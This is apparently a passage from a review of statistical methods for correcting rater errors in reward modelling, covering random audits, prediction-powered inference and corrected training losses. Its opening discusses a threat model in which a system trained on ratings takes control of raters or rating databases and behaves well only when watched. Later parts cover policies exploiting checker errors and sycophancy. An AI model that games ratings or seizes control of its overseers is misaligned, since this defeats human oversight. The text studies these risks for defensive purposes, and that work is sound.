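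The stronger argument is that training favours a system that aims for high ratings over one that aims for what people want, because the first earns more reward whenever the highest-rated action differs from the best one. Once released, a system that aims for ratings has options it never had in training, such as taking control of the raters or of the database that stores their ratings. Penalising such behaviour in simulations may not help, because a system that understands its training can learn to avoid it only when the real raters would see it and mark it down.

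In experiments, policies find and exploit systematic errors, even rare ones, without anyone intending it. There is some evidence that the problem gets worse as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without an answer key that caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. But when Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one did not over-optimise more.

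**Training may not find the solution that predicts raters' errors.** The sceptic in the dialogue suggests that a model learns simple lessons, such as not hurting people, long before it can model its raters in detail, and that those lessons may last. The other participant replies that simple habits won't cover new situations, and that a more general system will rely on them less. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, which supports Yudkowsky's argument for some errors and weakens it for others. A model should easily learn "longer is better", because it is simpler than a full account of what makes an answer good. But predicting when a person would fail to notice a takeover requires a detailed model of that person. The experiments with checkers concern simple errors, so they provide little evidence about complicated ones.

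**Optimisation is limited.** Under the optimal policy, no answer can become more than exp(R/τ) times as likely as it was under the reference model, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores and τ is the weight of the penalty. If R is 2 and τ is 1, the limit is 7.4 times, so something the reference model does once in a million answers remains very rare. At τ = 0.1 the limit is 485 million times, which gives no protection. The penalty also measures how much behaviour changes, not how harmful the change is, and Gao and colleagues point out that a tiny, well-targeted change can matter a great deal. A commenter on the dialogue suspects that optimists are thinking of chatbots that imitate text and receive some feedback, while pessimists are thinking of systems that optimise much harder.

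**A capable model can do better than its labels.** In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 consistently outperformed the model that labelled its data. It already had much of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training method encouraged it to favour its own confident answers over the labels, but ordinary training on the weak labels recovered far less of its ability. The group also warned that human errors may be easier for a model to imitate than a small model's errors.

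Later results suggest that weak-to-strong generalisation works best when the errors are random, because the model then has no pattern of mistakes to copy. Consistent with this, the model with 40% of its rewards reversed reached 72%, while the models trained on plausible wrong answers lost accuracy. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with AI judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a policy, while training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse. Weak-to-strong generalisation is therefore a weaker reply to Yudkowsky than it first appears, because his argument is about regular errors.

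The evidence makes the argument's mechanism credible but doesn't establish its conclusion. Optimising for a biased target often improves a policy before harming it, and developers who measure the true quality can stop in time. For that to work, someone must be able to tell when quality starts to fall. With GPT-4o this took a few days, because the flattery was obvious to anyone who read the answers. Yudkowsky is concerned with systems whose faults people can't see, or can't correct once they see them, and none of these experiments tested such a system.

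## Correcting labels with a random audit

A developer can check for falling quality by having experts rejudge a few hundred randomly chosen answers, since having them check every answer would cost too much. The differences between the experts' verdicts and the raters' verdicts show how far off the raters are on average, and the developer can use that average to correct the total for all the answers. Among methods for correcting labels, this is the closest statistical counterpart to the fractionator.

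Suppose raters judge 10,000 answers and mark 70% of them correct. Experts audit 500 of these answers, drawn at random, and reverse 80 "correct" verdicts and 20 "incorrect" ones. The raters therefore accepted a net 60 too many of the 500, or 12%. Subtracting 12 points from 70% gives an estimate that 58% of the 10,000 answers are correct.

Suppose raters accept 7,000 of 10,000 answers as correct, and an audit of 500 answers chosen at random finds 80 wrongly accepted and 20 wrongly rejected. Each answer had a 1 in 20 chance of being audited, so each audited answer represents 20. Raters therefore wrongly accepted an estimated 1,600 answers and wrongly rejected an estimated 400. The estimated number of correct answers is 7,000 − 1,600 + 400 = 5,800.

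### Why the raters' errors cancel

The same calculation can be written for a single answer:

corrected value = prediction + (R/π) × (better label − prediction)

The prediction is the cheap label, whether it comes from a rater or from a model. R is 1 if the answer is in the audit sample and 0 if it isn't, and π is its inclusion probability. With 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", the example gives these values:

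| Answer | Corrected value |
|---|---|
| Not audited | The rater's verdict, 0 or 1 |
| Audited, and the expert agrees | The rater's verdict, 0 or 1 |
| Audited, rated correct but actually wrong | 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19 |
| Audited, rated incorrect but actually correct | 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20 |

A value of −19 makes no sense as a verdict on one answer. Only averages of these values mean anything.

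To see that the average is unbiased, take one answer with prediction p and expert label y. Both are fixed, and only R is random. R equals 1 with probability π, so R/π averages π × 1/π = 1. Over all the audit samples the developer could have drawn, the corrected value therefore averages

p + 1 × (y − p) = y

The prediction cancels out for every answer, so the estimate for all 10,000 is unbiased however bad the predictions are. If every prediction is 0, the estimator reduces to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

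The proof doesn't depend on how raters err, just as the fractionator's proof doesn't depend on the shape of cells. The estimate would still be unbiased if all the raters shared one misconception. But π has to be known and above zero for every answer, and the predictions can't depend on which answers are drawn. The experts also have to be right, so the recognition condition now applies to them instead of the raters.

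### How much the cheap labels help

The developer could also ignore the raters and use the 500 expert labels alone, which is unbiased too. The raters' labels only add precision. Survey statisticians have known the correction since 1976 as the difference estimator, as Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out. For n audited items out of N, its variance is

(1 − n/N) × S² / n

where S² is the variance of the differences between better labels and predictions. In the example the difference is −1 for 16% of audited answers, +1 for 4% and 0 for the rest, so S² is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186. The standard error is about 1.9 percentage points. For expert labels alone, S² is the variance of the labels themselves, 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244, and the standard error is about 2.2 points.

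That is a small gain for 10,000 labels. Without the raters, the experts would have to judge about 650 answers instead of 500 to reach a standard error of 1.9 points. Better raters would help more. If the experts had reversed only 20 of the raters' "correct" verdicts and 5 of their "incorrect" ones, the standard error would have been 1.0 point.

Very bad labels make the estimate less precise. If the raters had marked a random 70% of answers as correct, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 2.9 points, larger than if their labels were ignored. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), when the audit is small, predictions (here, the raters' labels) help if their variance is less than twice their covariance with the true labels.

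*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the predictions a weight λ. The best weight for estimating an average is the covariance of labels and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. If 350 of the 500 audited answers had a "correct" rating, the best weight in the example is 0.134/0.21 = 0.64, and the standard error falls to 1.7 points. If the predictions are useless, the weight is close to zero and the estimate is close to the plain average of the expert labels. But the developer has to estimate λ from the audit, so in a very small audit weak predictions can still make the estimate somewhat less precise. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data that puts the break-even correlation at 1/√(n − 2), or 0.2 for 27 audited items.

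### Two versions for machine learning

In 2023 two groups brought the correction to machine learning. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. They acknowledged that for an average, their method is the difference estimator. For the rest, they use the labelled data to measure how prediction errors distort the analysis, then remove that distortion.

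They tested the method on six datasets that already had good labels, hiding most of the labels in each trial. The table shows how many labels they needed to answer some of the questions with statistical confidence:

| Question | Labels with predictions | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Are chemically modified sites more common in disordered parts of proteins? | 316 | 799 |
| Do more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 |
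| Is the median expression of a yeast gene above a set level? | 764 | 900 |
| Did the Amazon lose any forest between 2000 and 2015? | 21 | 35 |

Across the six datasets, the saving ranged from about 15% to 60%. Treating the predictions as true gave an interval that missed the right answer every time. For galaxies, the "right answer" came from volunteers who classified images online, so the method recovers what the volunteers would have said.

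Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for social scientists who use language models to label documents. The researcher decides each document's chance of going to an expert, and then:

1. splits the documents at random into five groups;
2. for each group, trains a model on the expert-labelled documents in the other four, so that it predicts the expert's label from the AI label and other features;
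3. puts that model's predictions into the correction formula;
4. uses the corrected values in the analysis, for example a regression.

The splitting keeps each document's own expert label out of its prediction. Without splitting, the model would look more accurate on audited documents than on the rest, and the correction would be too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) later added a similar step to prediction-powered inference, which had assumed a model trained on separate data.

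Egami and colleagues first showed how little it takes to spoil an analysis. In a simulated regression with AI labels that were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence interval contained the truth only 40% of the time. They then estimated how common each category was in 17 sets of real documents, with 100 expert labels per set. Three of the results, with errors in percentage points:

| | Misinformation | Toxicity | Emotion |
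|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI labels | 77.6% | 56.6% | 70.3% |
| Bias of the AI labels | 9.0 | 34.8 | 2.0 |
| Typical total error, AI labels alone | 9.2 | 34.9 | 2.9 |
| Typical total error, expert labels alone | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Typical total error, corrected | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

The correction removed almost all the bias in each case, but it gave much more precise estimates than the expert labels alone only where the AI labels were fairly good. For emotion, the uncorrected labels had the smallest total error, because their bias happened to be small. A researcher couldn't have known that without an audit, and the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the truth only 67% of the time.

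*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets with four AI labellers. Design-based supervised learning was more accurate on average, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and expert labels alone. The researchers couldn't find out why. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. This is consistent with the results with 100, because this benchmark estimated regressions with five coefficients, which need more data than a single percentage.

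Neither method can correct for an audit sample that isn't random. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) found that when the human sample was skewed, using it to correct AI predictions gave a larger error than using the skewed sample alone. If the sampling chances are unequal but known, weights solve the problem, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a version for weighted surveys.

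### Comparing two chatbots needs two corrections

A correction that is unbiased for all the answers together can still be biased for each part. The two chatbots from earlier are both correct half the time, but raters mark 60% of the old one's answers and 70% of the new one's as correct. If the developer audits equal numbers of answers from both and pools the results, the average correction is −15 points, which changes the estimates to 45% and 55%. Their average is right, but the new chatbot still wrongly appears 10 points better.

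Mozer proves that this bias equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, and that a larger audit doesn't reduce it. The solution is to correct each group using its own audited items. Here the corrections are −10 and −20 points, and both chatbots come out at 50%. Survey statisticians routinely correct groups separately, but Mozer finds that work on prediction-powered inference mostly omits this advice. The same problem arises if an AI labeller changes between the audit and the rest of the labelling, which can happen when a provider updates its model without notice.

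### When the audit labels are unreliable too

In many projects, experts don't judge every audited item. Two ordinary raters label each one, and an expert settles some of them. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the correction to this arrangement:

1. Every item has an automated label.
2. Each item has a known chance π of entering the audit, where two people label it.
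3. Each audited item has a known chance ρ of also receiving an adjudicated label, A.

One solution is to throw away the two ordinary labels and correct the automated ones with the adjudicated labels alone. That is unbiased, but it wastes information. Chew and Williams instead apply the correction twice:

M = μ + (V/ρ) × (A − μ)

final value = g + (R/π) × (M − g)

Here μ predicts the adjudicated label from everything known about an audited item, including the two human labels. V is 1 if the item has an adjudicated label and 0 otherwise. The prediction g uses only information available for every item.

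Suppose an item's adjudicated label would be 0, but the automated label is misleading, so g is 0.7. Both raters are fooled too, so μ is 0.9. With π = 0.1 and ρ = 0.25, there are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Final value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not audited | 0.900 | 0.7 | 0.6300 |
| Audited only | 0.075 | 0.7 + 10 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 2.7 | 0.2025 |
| Audited and adjudicated | 0.025 | 0.7 + 10 × (−2.7 − 0.7) = −33.3 | −0.8325 |

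In the last row, M is 0.9 + 4 × (0 − 0.9) = −2.7. The final column adds up to exactly 0, the adjudicated label, although both predictions were badly wrong. The general proof uses the earlier argument twice. The average of M over the random choice of items to adjudicate is A, and the average of the final value over the random choice of items to audit is then also A. This holds even if the two raters are biased and their errors are related.

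Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 items at a time, with 10% audited. Hard items misled both raters and the automated labels, so their errors were related. The aim was to estimate a regression slope, which describes how strongly the true label depends on a feature of the items. Its true value was 1. They ran 1,000 simulations in each of three scenarios:

| | Good automated labels, reliable raters | Middling | Weak automated labels, unreliable raters |
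|---|---|---|---|
| Share of audited items adjudicated | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Reduction in typical error compared with adjudicated labels alone | 17% | 10% | 1% |

Both unbiased methods gave 95% intervals that contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. Estimates that treated the automated labels, one rater's labels or the majority vote as correct were 0.41 to 0.85 too low, and their intervals never contained the true value. The majority vote failed because the two raters tended to make the same mistakes.

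The reduction is largest when adjudication is rare and the ordinary labels predict the adjudicator's decisions well. In the hardest scenario, the ordinary labels added very little information to the automated labels, so the method performed about as well as adjudicated labels alone.

The nested correction did less well at estimating a simple percentage. In the hardest scenario, the typical error in the share of positive items was 3.4 percentage points with the nested correction, but 2.3 points when the majority vote was used as the audit label. The raters' false positives and false negatives partly cancelled in the total. But the majority-vote intervals contained the true value only 43% of the time, so a researcher relying on them would have been far too confident.

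Chew and Williams also used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowdworkers had rated for personal attacks. Because the true labels are unknown, they set aside some of the crowdworkers as a panel and inferred reference labels from its ratings. They redrew the audit 200 times and estimated how attacks relate to whether the writer was logged in. The reference slope was −1.42. With the majority vote as the audit label, the estimated slope was off by 0.33 on average. The typical error was 0.098 with adjudicated labels alone and 0.083 with the nested correction, about 15% lower.

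Defining the truth instead as the share of the panel that saw an attack changed the result. The majority vote then had almost no bias and a typical error of 0.041, compared with 0.057 for the nested correction. If the target is what crowdworkers think on average, their labels are already close to unbiased, and correcting them only adds random error.

### Modelling how raters err

The main alternative to a random audit is to describe the raters' mistakes with a model and work backwards. Suppose raters accept a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the share they mark correct is m = sθ + f(1 − θ), so

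θ = (m − f) / (s − f)

In the example, if the raters marked 350 of the 500 audited answers correct, they accepted 270 of the 290 correct answers and 80 of the 210 wrong ones. That gives s = 0.93 and f = 0.38, and the formula corrects 70% to 58%, the same result as before.

A developer can reuse s and f to avoid paying for another audit, but the estimate will be biased if those rates have changed. Suppose a new chatbot is also correct 58% of the time but writes more convincingly, so raters accept half of its wrong answers. They mark 75% of its answers as correct, and the formula with the old rates gives 67%, which is 9 points too high. The standard error calculated from 10,000 labels is only 0.8 points, less than half that of the audit, because it doesn't include this bias. Abercrombie's correction has the same problem when a biologist uses an old cell height and the height has since changed.

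Latent class models need no expert labels. They treat the true label as unknown and infer each rater's error rate from how often the raters agree, but they have to assume something about how the raters' errors are related. The earlier raters are each wrong 20% of the time and share half of their mistakes, so two of them agree on 82% of items. A model that assumes equally accurate raters with independent errors would infer an error rate of about 10%, half the true rate.

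More flexible models allow for related errors, but the data may not show which model is right. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on judging medical tests without a perfect reference. It cites studies in which latent class models with different assumptions about related errors all fitted the data well but gave different accuracy estimates for the same tests.

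Relying on a model's predicted labels can give much more precise estimates if the model is roughly right. When Chew and Williams left out the adjudication step of their correction and used only the predicted labels μ, the typical error fell from 0.117 to 0.066 in the middling scenario and from 0.255 to 0.123 in the hardest. The 95% intervals, however, contained the truth only 26% and 7% of the time, because the calculation treated the predicted labels as exact. A better formula for the interval might fix this, but only while the model stays roughly right. Egami and colleagues accept that a researcher who cares only about typical error may do better with predicted labels. Predicted labels are a poor choice for a developer who wants to detect a new kind of error, because an old model is least reliable when raters start to err in a new way.

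### Why auditing only disputed answers fails

Sending experts only the answers that raters disagree about, or that software flags as suspicious, gives every other answer an inclusion probability of zero, though it seems a better use of the experts' time than a random draw.

Suppose two raters judge 10,000 answers. They both accept 6,000, but 800 of these contain fabrications that neither rater notices. They both correctly reject 2,000. They disagree about the remaining 2,000, half of which are correct. The true number of correct answers is 5,200 + 1,000 = 6,200, or 62%. If experts settle all 2,000 disputes and the developer trusts the raters on everything else, the estimate is 6,000 + 1,000 = 7,000, or 70%, because the experts never see the 800 answers that both raters wrongly accepted.

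Now suppose the experts audit one in 10 of the disputed answers and one in 20 of the agreed ones, 600 in all. On average they find 40 of the fabrications, each of which counts for 20, so the estimate averages 62%. The standard error is about 1.3 points. If the experts audited only one in 200 of the agreed answers, the estimate would still be unbiased, but each fabrication they found would count for 200 and the standard error would be 3.8 points.

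Medical laboratories made this mistake for years. They evaluated a new test against an older, imperfect one by retesting only the samples on which the two disagreed, a practice called discrepant resolution. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, call this the traditional approach. Retesting can turn a disagreement into a success for the new test, but samples that both tests got wrong are never retested, so the new test tends to look too good. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* specifically discusses the practice and its problems. Some newer designs also retest a sample of the agreed cases, though Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call for more research on whether these designs remove enough of the bias.

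Disputed answers can still have a higher chance of selection. Since 1934, survey statisticians have recommended sampling more heavily from the groups where errors vary most, which are often the disputed items. In two of the three scenarios Chew and Williams simulated, a disputed item was about 11 times as likely as an agreed one to reach the adjudicator, and the estimates stayed nearly unbiased. They suggest auditing 10 to 20% of items and adjudicating 10 to 25% of those, with a minimum chance of adjudication for agreed items.

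The developer also has to record these chances when drawing the sample. If staff reviewed whatever looked suspicious, nobody can work out the chances afterwards, as with the arbitrarily chosen lung sections.

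## Building randomisation into feedback collection and training

An audit corrects labels after raters have given them. A developer can also randomise earlier, when choosing which answers to label, who judges them and what the raters see.

### Sampling prompts, pairs and raters

Before collecting labels, the developer has to decide which prompts and answers the labels should describe, for example every prompt that users sent last month and the current model's answers to them. A prompt missing from the list the developer samples from cannot be selected. If users can opt out of data collection, the labels describe only the users who stayed in.

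The developer then draws prompts at random and records each one's inclusion probability. Suppose the list holds a million prompts, of which 20,000 are medical. The developer draws 1,000 medical prompts and 2,000 others, so each medical prompt has a 1 in 20 chance of being drawn and each other prompt has a 1 in 490 chance. If raters err on 20% of medical answers and 5% of the rest, the sample contains 300 errors in 3,000 answers, or 10%. Weighting each medical error by 20 and each other error by 490 removes the bias from oversampling medical prompts and gives 53,000 errors in a million, or 5.3%, the true rate.

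Collecting one pair of answers for each of many prompts usually provides more information than collecting many pairs for a few prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between an automatic checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt. If raters' errors were as strongly correlated, labels on eight such answers would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent labels.

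Raters should also get their items at random. If the strictest raters judge the new model and others judge the old one, the raters' strictness looks like a fault of the new model. Random assignment turns this bias into random error, and having every rater judge both models removes most of it. Neither method changes the errors that all raters share.

Random assignment would also help test the rater-state hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain from safety labelling could carry over when the same workers later compare chatbot answers. If workers do both tasks anyway, a developer could randomise which comes first and see whether those who did safety labelling first prefer answers that are more validating. The developer would have to keep records of each rater's tasks, which public datasets often lack.

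### Answer order and source

Suppose raters pick the answer on the left 55% of the time when two answers are equally good. If a developer always puts the new model on the left, it will win 55% of comparisons against an equally good old model. If the order is random, the new model will win 55% of the time on the left and 45% on the right, which averages to the correct 50%. Position still affects the labels, but as random error that favours neither model. If the developer records the order, they can also estimate the size of the effect from the difference between the two win rates.

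In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that AI judges favour the answer shown first, longer answers, and answers from models like themselves. They randomised the order of the answers when they used AI judges to evaluate their own method.

Hiding which model wrote each answer stops raters from judging the company instead of the text. As noted earlier, annotators with negative attitudes towards AI made more unnecessary corrections, which suggests that raters' opinions can affect their judgements. The developer should also equalise response times, since speed can reveal which model is answering or win votes by itself.

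Hiding the name doesn't help if the rater recognises the style. An AI judge can favour its own kind of writing even when the answers are unlabelled. Xia and colleagues built such a judge by making it favour answers it would have been likely to write itself.

### Editing one feature at random

Longer answers are often better answers, so existing comparisons can't easily show how much raters reward length itself. A randomised edit can:

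1. The developer draws pairs at random and picks one answer in each.
2. For a random half of the pairs, an editor pads that answer with a paragraph that repeats what it already says.
3. Raters compare the answers without knowing about the edits.
4. The developer subtracts the win rate of the unpadded answers from that of the padded ones.

Because the padding is assigned at random, the two groups differ on average only in the padding. With n comparisons, the standard error of the difference is about 1/√n, or 2.5 percentage points for 1,600. If the picked answers win 50% of the time without padding and 56% with it, the effect is 6 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, this shift corresponds to a reward increase of about 0.24 for repeating the same content.

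Hosking and colleagues' experiment on confident tone was similar, but they had models write new answers in each tone, so the content changed too. The later experiment that added hedges to answers isolated tone better. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparable test on an AI grader that scores reasoning steps. After researchers trained a policy against the grader, they rephrased the policy's answers, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. If the rephrasing kept the reasoning intact, that part of the gain came from wording.

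Agreement with the user is harder to vary by editing the answer, because changing a correction into agreement also makes a true answer false. The developer can instead edit the prompt, adding a sentence to a random half of the prompts that says the user believes a particular misconception. With or without that sentence, raters compare the same two answers, one correcting the misconception and one endorsing it. If the endorsing answer wins 30% of the time without the sentence and 40% with it, agreement with the user's stated belief raises its win rate by 10 percentage points.

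These experiments measure what raters respond to, which isn't always an error. For example, repeating a point may help a confused reader. Someone still has to judge whether the edit changed the answer's quality, so the recognition condition applies to edits too.

### The audited training loss

The audit correction also works for training. For each pair of answers, let ℓ(rater) be the model's loss if the rater's choice counts as correct, and ℓ(expert) its loss if the expert's does. The audited loss is the average over all pairs of

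ℓ(rater) + (R/π) × (ℓ(expert) − ℓ(rater))

where R again marks the audited pairs and π is each pair's inclusion probability. R/π averages 1, so for a fixed model the rater's loss cancels, as the prediction did before. The average over all possible audits is the loss the model would have if experts had labelled every pair.

With the Bradley-Terry model, the correction is zero if the expert agrees with the rater. If they disagree, it is −d/π, where d is the model's reward for the expert's choice minus its reward for the rater's. This follows because −log σ(d) + log σ(−d) = −d.

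A small π makes this noisy. One disputed pair adds a variance of (1/π − 1) × d². If d is 1, that is 19 when experts audit one pair in 20 and 199 when they audit one in 200. Training on small batches makes the noise worse. At π = 1/20, a batch of 128 pairs contains about six audited pairs. If experts overrule raters a fifth of the time, the batch averages 1.3 disagreements, each with a weight of 20. One batch may have none and the next may have three, so training is unsteady. Drawing a fixed number of audited pairs for every batch helps, but it doesn't add expert judgements.

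The proof also stops applying once the model has trained on the audit, because the model then depends on which pairs were audited. For a disputed pair with π = 1/20, the whole expression equals −log σ(d) − 19d, which keeps falling as d grows. A model that can memorise pairs could therefore reduce its loss without limit by making its scores more extreme on a few audited disagreements, without learning anything about other pairs. Developers need to keep some audited pairs out of training and check the loss on those.

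Frankel and colleagues prove that the variance of an unbiased training step can't fall below S/n, however many cheap labels are added. Here n is the number of trusted labels, and S is the variance in their effect on training that the cheap labels don't predict. If the correlation between the two kinds of label is 0.8, S is 36% of the original variance, so cheap labels can reduce the variance no more than having 2.8 times as many trusted labels would.

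Their method, ABC-Align, goes below this limit by leaving in part of the bias. It applies a share a of the correction, so a fraction 1 − a of the cheap labels' bias B remains. With plenty of cheap labels, the best share is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

If B² equals S/n, correcting half the bias is best and halves the expected squared error. With ten times as many trusted labels, the best fraction to correct, a, rises to 0.91.

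Frankel and colleagues tested this by training reward models on a public preference dataset. They kept the dataset's own labels for 5% of the pairs and had weaker AI models label the rest. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs:

| Cheap labeller's agreement with the dataset | Trusted labels only | Both pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
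| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The labeller in the last row is an untrained model that agrees with the dataset half the time, so its labels give no information about which answer is better. ABC-Align still gained 5 points with them. Something other than the labels' content must have helped, and it may have contributed to the other rows too. ABC-Align also has to estimate B from the few trusted labels, so it will underestimate a bias that rarely shows up in them and leave most of that bias in place.

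### When the audited answers come from another model

Expert labels often come from an older dataset in which other models wrote the answers. Xia and colleagues adapt the audited loss to this case for DPO, which trains a model directly on preferences without a separate reward model. They weight each audited correction by the probability that the current model would write both answers, divided by the probability that the models used for the older dataset would.

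They tested the method on three tasks, each with a different bias built into the AI judge. Between 63% and 67% of the judge's labels agreed with the target labels, which were available for 20% of the data. The table shows how often the trained policy's answers beat a fixed comparison:

| Task and built-in bias | Mixed labels | Corrected | Target labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, favours the first answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
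| Summaries, favours length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue, favours its own style | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed about 55%, 29% and 35% of the gap to a policy that used target labels throughout. The film-review task is a weak test of systematic error. Both answers in each AI-labelled pair came from the same model, so a preference for the first answer should act much like random error. A sentiment classifier or another chatbot, rather than a person, supplied the target labels for these tests, and each result comes from a single training run. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit for image generators, largest where the synthetic labels differed most from human preferences.

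Xia and colleagues had to estimate the weights, and errors in those estimates add a term to the method's possible loss of quality. That term vanishes if the weights are known. A developer can know them by having the current model generate the audited pairs, which makes every weight 1, or by storing the probability of each answer when a model generates it.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) need the same information for the method in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, which estimates how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to those of the reference model. The method predicts this with a preference model, then corrects the result using weighted differences between the predictions and people's real choices. The estimate approaches the true value with more data if either the preference model or the assumed reference policy is right, which is why statisticians call it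 doubly robust. In a test where the true figure was 68.1%, they replaced the preference model with random numbers, used the wrong reference policy, or did both. Only doing both left a large error that barely shrank beyond 800 examples.

This method protects against errors in the model of how people choose, but it doesn't correct the choices themselves. If raters prefer flattery, the method correctly estimates that they will prefer a flattering policy. To correct for that, the developer needs to replace the raters' choices with experts' choices.

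### CleanRM

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, train a reward model on many unreliable ratings and a few clean ones. Their method covers ratings of single answers, such as likes, and they leave pairs for future work. It gives every answer two error rates, the chance μ that a good answer gets a bad rating and the chance ν that a bad answer gets a good one, and proceeds in two stages:

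1. A network estimates μ and ν for each answer. Software uses them to convert the unreliable ratings into estimates of the true ones, and adjusts the network until answers and ratings together resemble the clean set.
2. The reward model trains on a loss that undoes the estimated errors.

Suppose μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.4, and write ℓ₁ for the loss if the answer is in fact good and ℓ₀ for the loss if it is in fact bad. The corrected loss is 1.2ℓ₁ − 0.2ℓ₀ after a good rating and 1.8ℓ₀ − 0.8ℓ₁ after a bad one. A bad answer gets a good rating 40% of the time, so its corrected loss averages 0.4 × (1.2ℓ₁ − 0.2ℓ₀) + 0.6 × (1.8ℓ₀ − 0.8ℓ₁) = ℓ₀, which is the correct value. But if raters give good ratings to 60% of such bad answers, perhaps because the answers sound authoritative, the average is 0.4ℓ₁ + 0.6ℓ₀, and training treats these answers as if 40% of them were good.

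CleanRM is therefore unbiased only if its error rates are right. In tests where 5% of the ratings were clean and the rest had simulated errors, it predicted clean ratings with lower squared error than more than 20 other methods. On a safety dataset, it explained 80% of the variation, compared with 77% for the best competitor and 65% for ordinary training. A policy trained with its rewards scored 0.79 on a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 0.75 and 0.67 for the other two methods. The main comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on the clean ratings alone, so it's unclear how much the unreliable ratings contributed.

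Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels from targeted expert audits or from several annotators. A targeted set differs from the rest of the data in the kinds of answers it contains, and CleanRM could treat that difference as rater error. Several annotators may share a misconception. Expert labels on a random sample would avoid the first problem, and also the second if the experts don't share the misconception.

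The assumptions behind these methods differ in whether good planning can make them true:

| Assumption | Can the developer guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| Every pair has a known chance of audit above zero | Yes, by drawing the audit at random |
| Clean and unreliable labels cover the same kinds of answer | Yes, by sampling both from one pool |
| The probability of generating each answer is known | Yes, by recording it at the time |
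| The estimated error rates are right (CleanRM) | No |
| The preference model is right (Xu and colleagues) | No, but the method doesn't need it if the reference policy is known |
| The trusted labels are right | No |

### Answers that no earlier audit could include

Unlike the tissue a biologist samples, a policy changes during training, so it starts to give answers that had no chance of being selected for an earlier audit.

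Weights can help only while the new policy's output stays close to the original model's. In the earlier example, fabricated answers rose from 1% to 52% of the output at τ = 0.25. An audit of 500 answers from the original model would contain about five fabrications. Each would need a weight of 52, so that together they represent more than half of what the new policy writes. Weights that large make training unstable, so Xu and colleagues limit them. Xia and colleagues also limit them, to 1.25, in a version of their method that trains on newly generated answers. When they raised the limit to about 1.43, the results got worse. Weights also can't correct for a kind of answer that the original model never gave, because the audit would contain no examples of it.

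Developers therefore have to repeat the audit on new answers. Frankel and colleagues did this at every step of training a model on school mathematics. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, an AI grader scored them all, and a trusted program also checked the answers to some problems. The developer could then re-estimate the grader's bias on the model's current answers. The model solved 72.1% of new problems when the program checked answers to 5% of the training problems, and 75.2% when it checked 30%. Checking answers with a program takes almost no effort, but experts can't stop to judge new ones at every step.

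How long a developer can wait between audits depends on how quickly the policy starts to exploit a fault in the score. In studies that Gupta and Joshi review, one policy settled on empty answers within about 170 training steps, and in two others the score and the true quality diverged after roughly 250 and 450 steps. These figures come from automatic checkers and small numbers of models, so they don't show how often to audit training on human feedback, but they suggest that a single audit at the end can come too late. A developer can pause training at set intervals, or whenever the KL divergence from the last audited version passes a limit, and audit a new random sample.

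### Errors too rare for a random audit

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a fault that raters reward. If experts audit 500 answers chosen at random, the chance that they find no such fault is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to audit about 3,000.

This would hardly matter for a cell count, because missing one cell in 1,000 changes the total by 0.1%, but training can make a rare fault common. If the reward model scores the faulty answers 2 points above all others, the optimal policy at τ = 0.25 multiplies their odds by e⁸, or about 3,000, which raises them from 0.1% of answers to about 75%.

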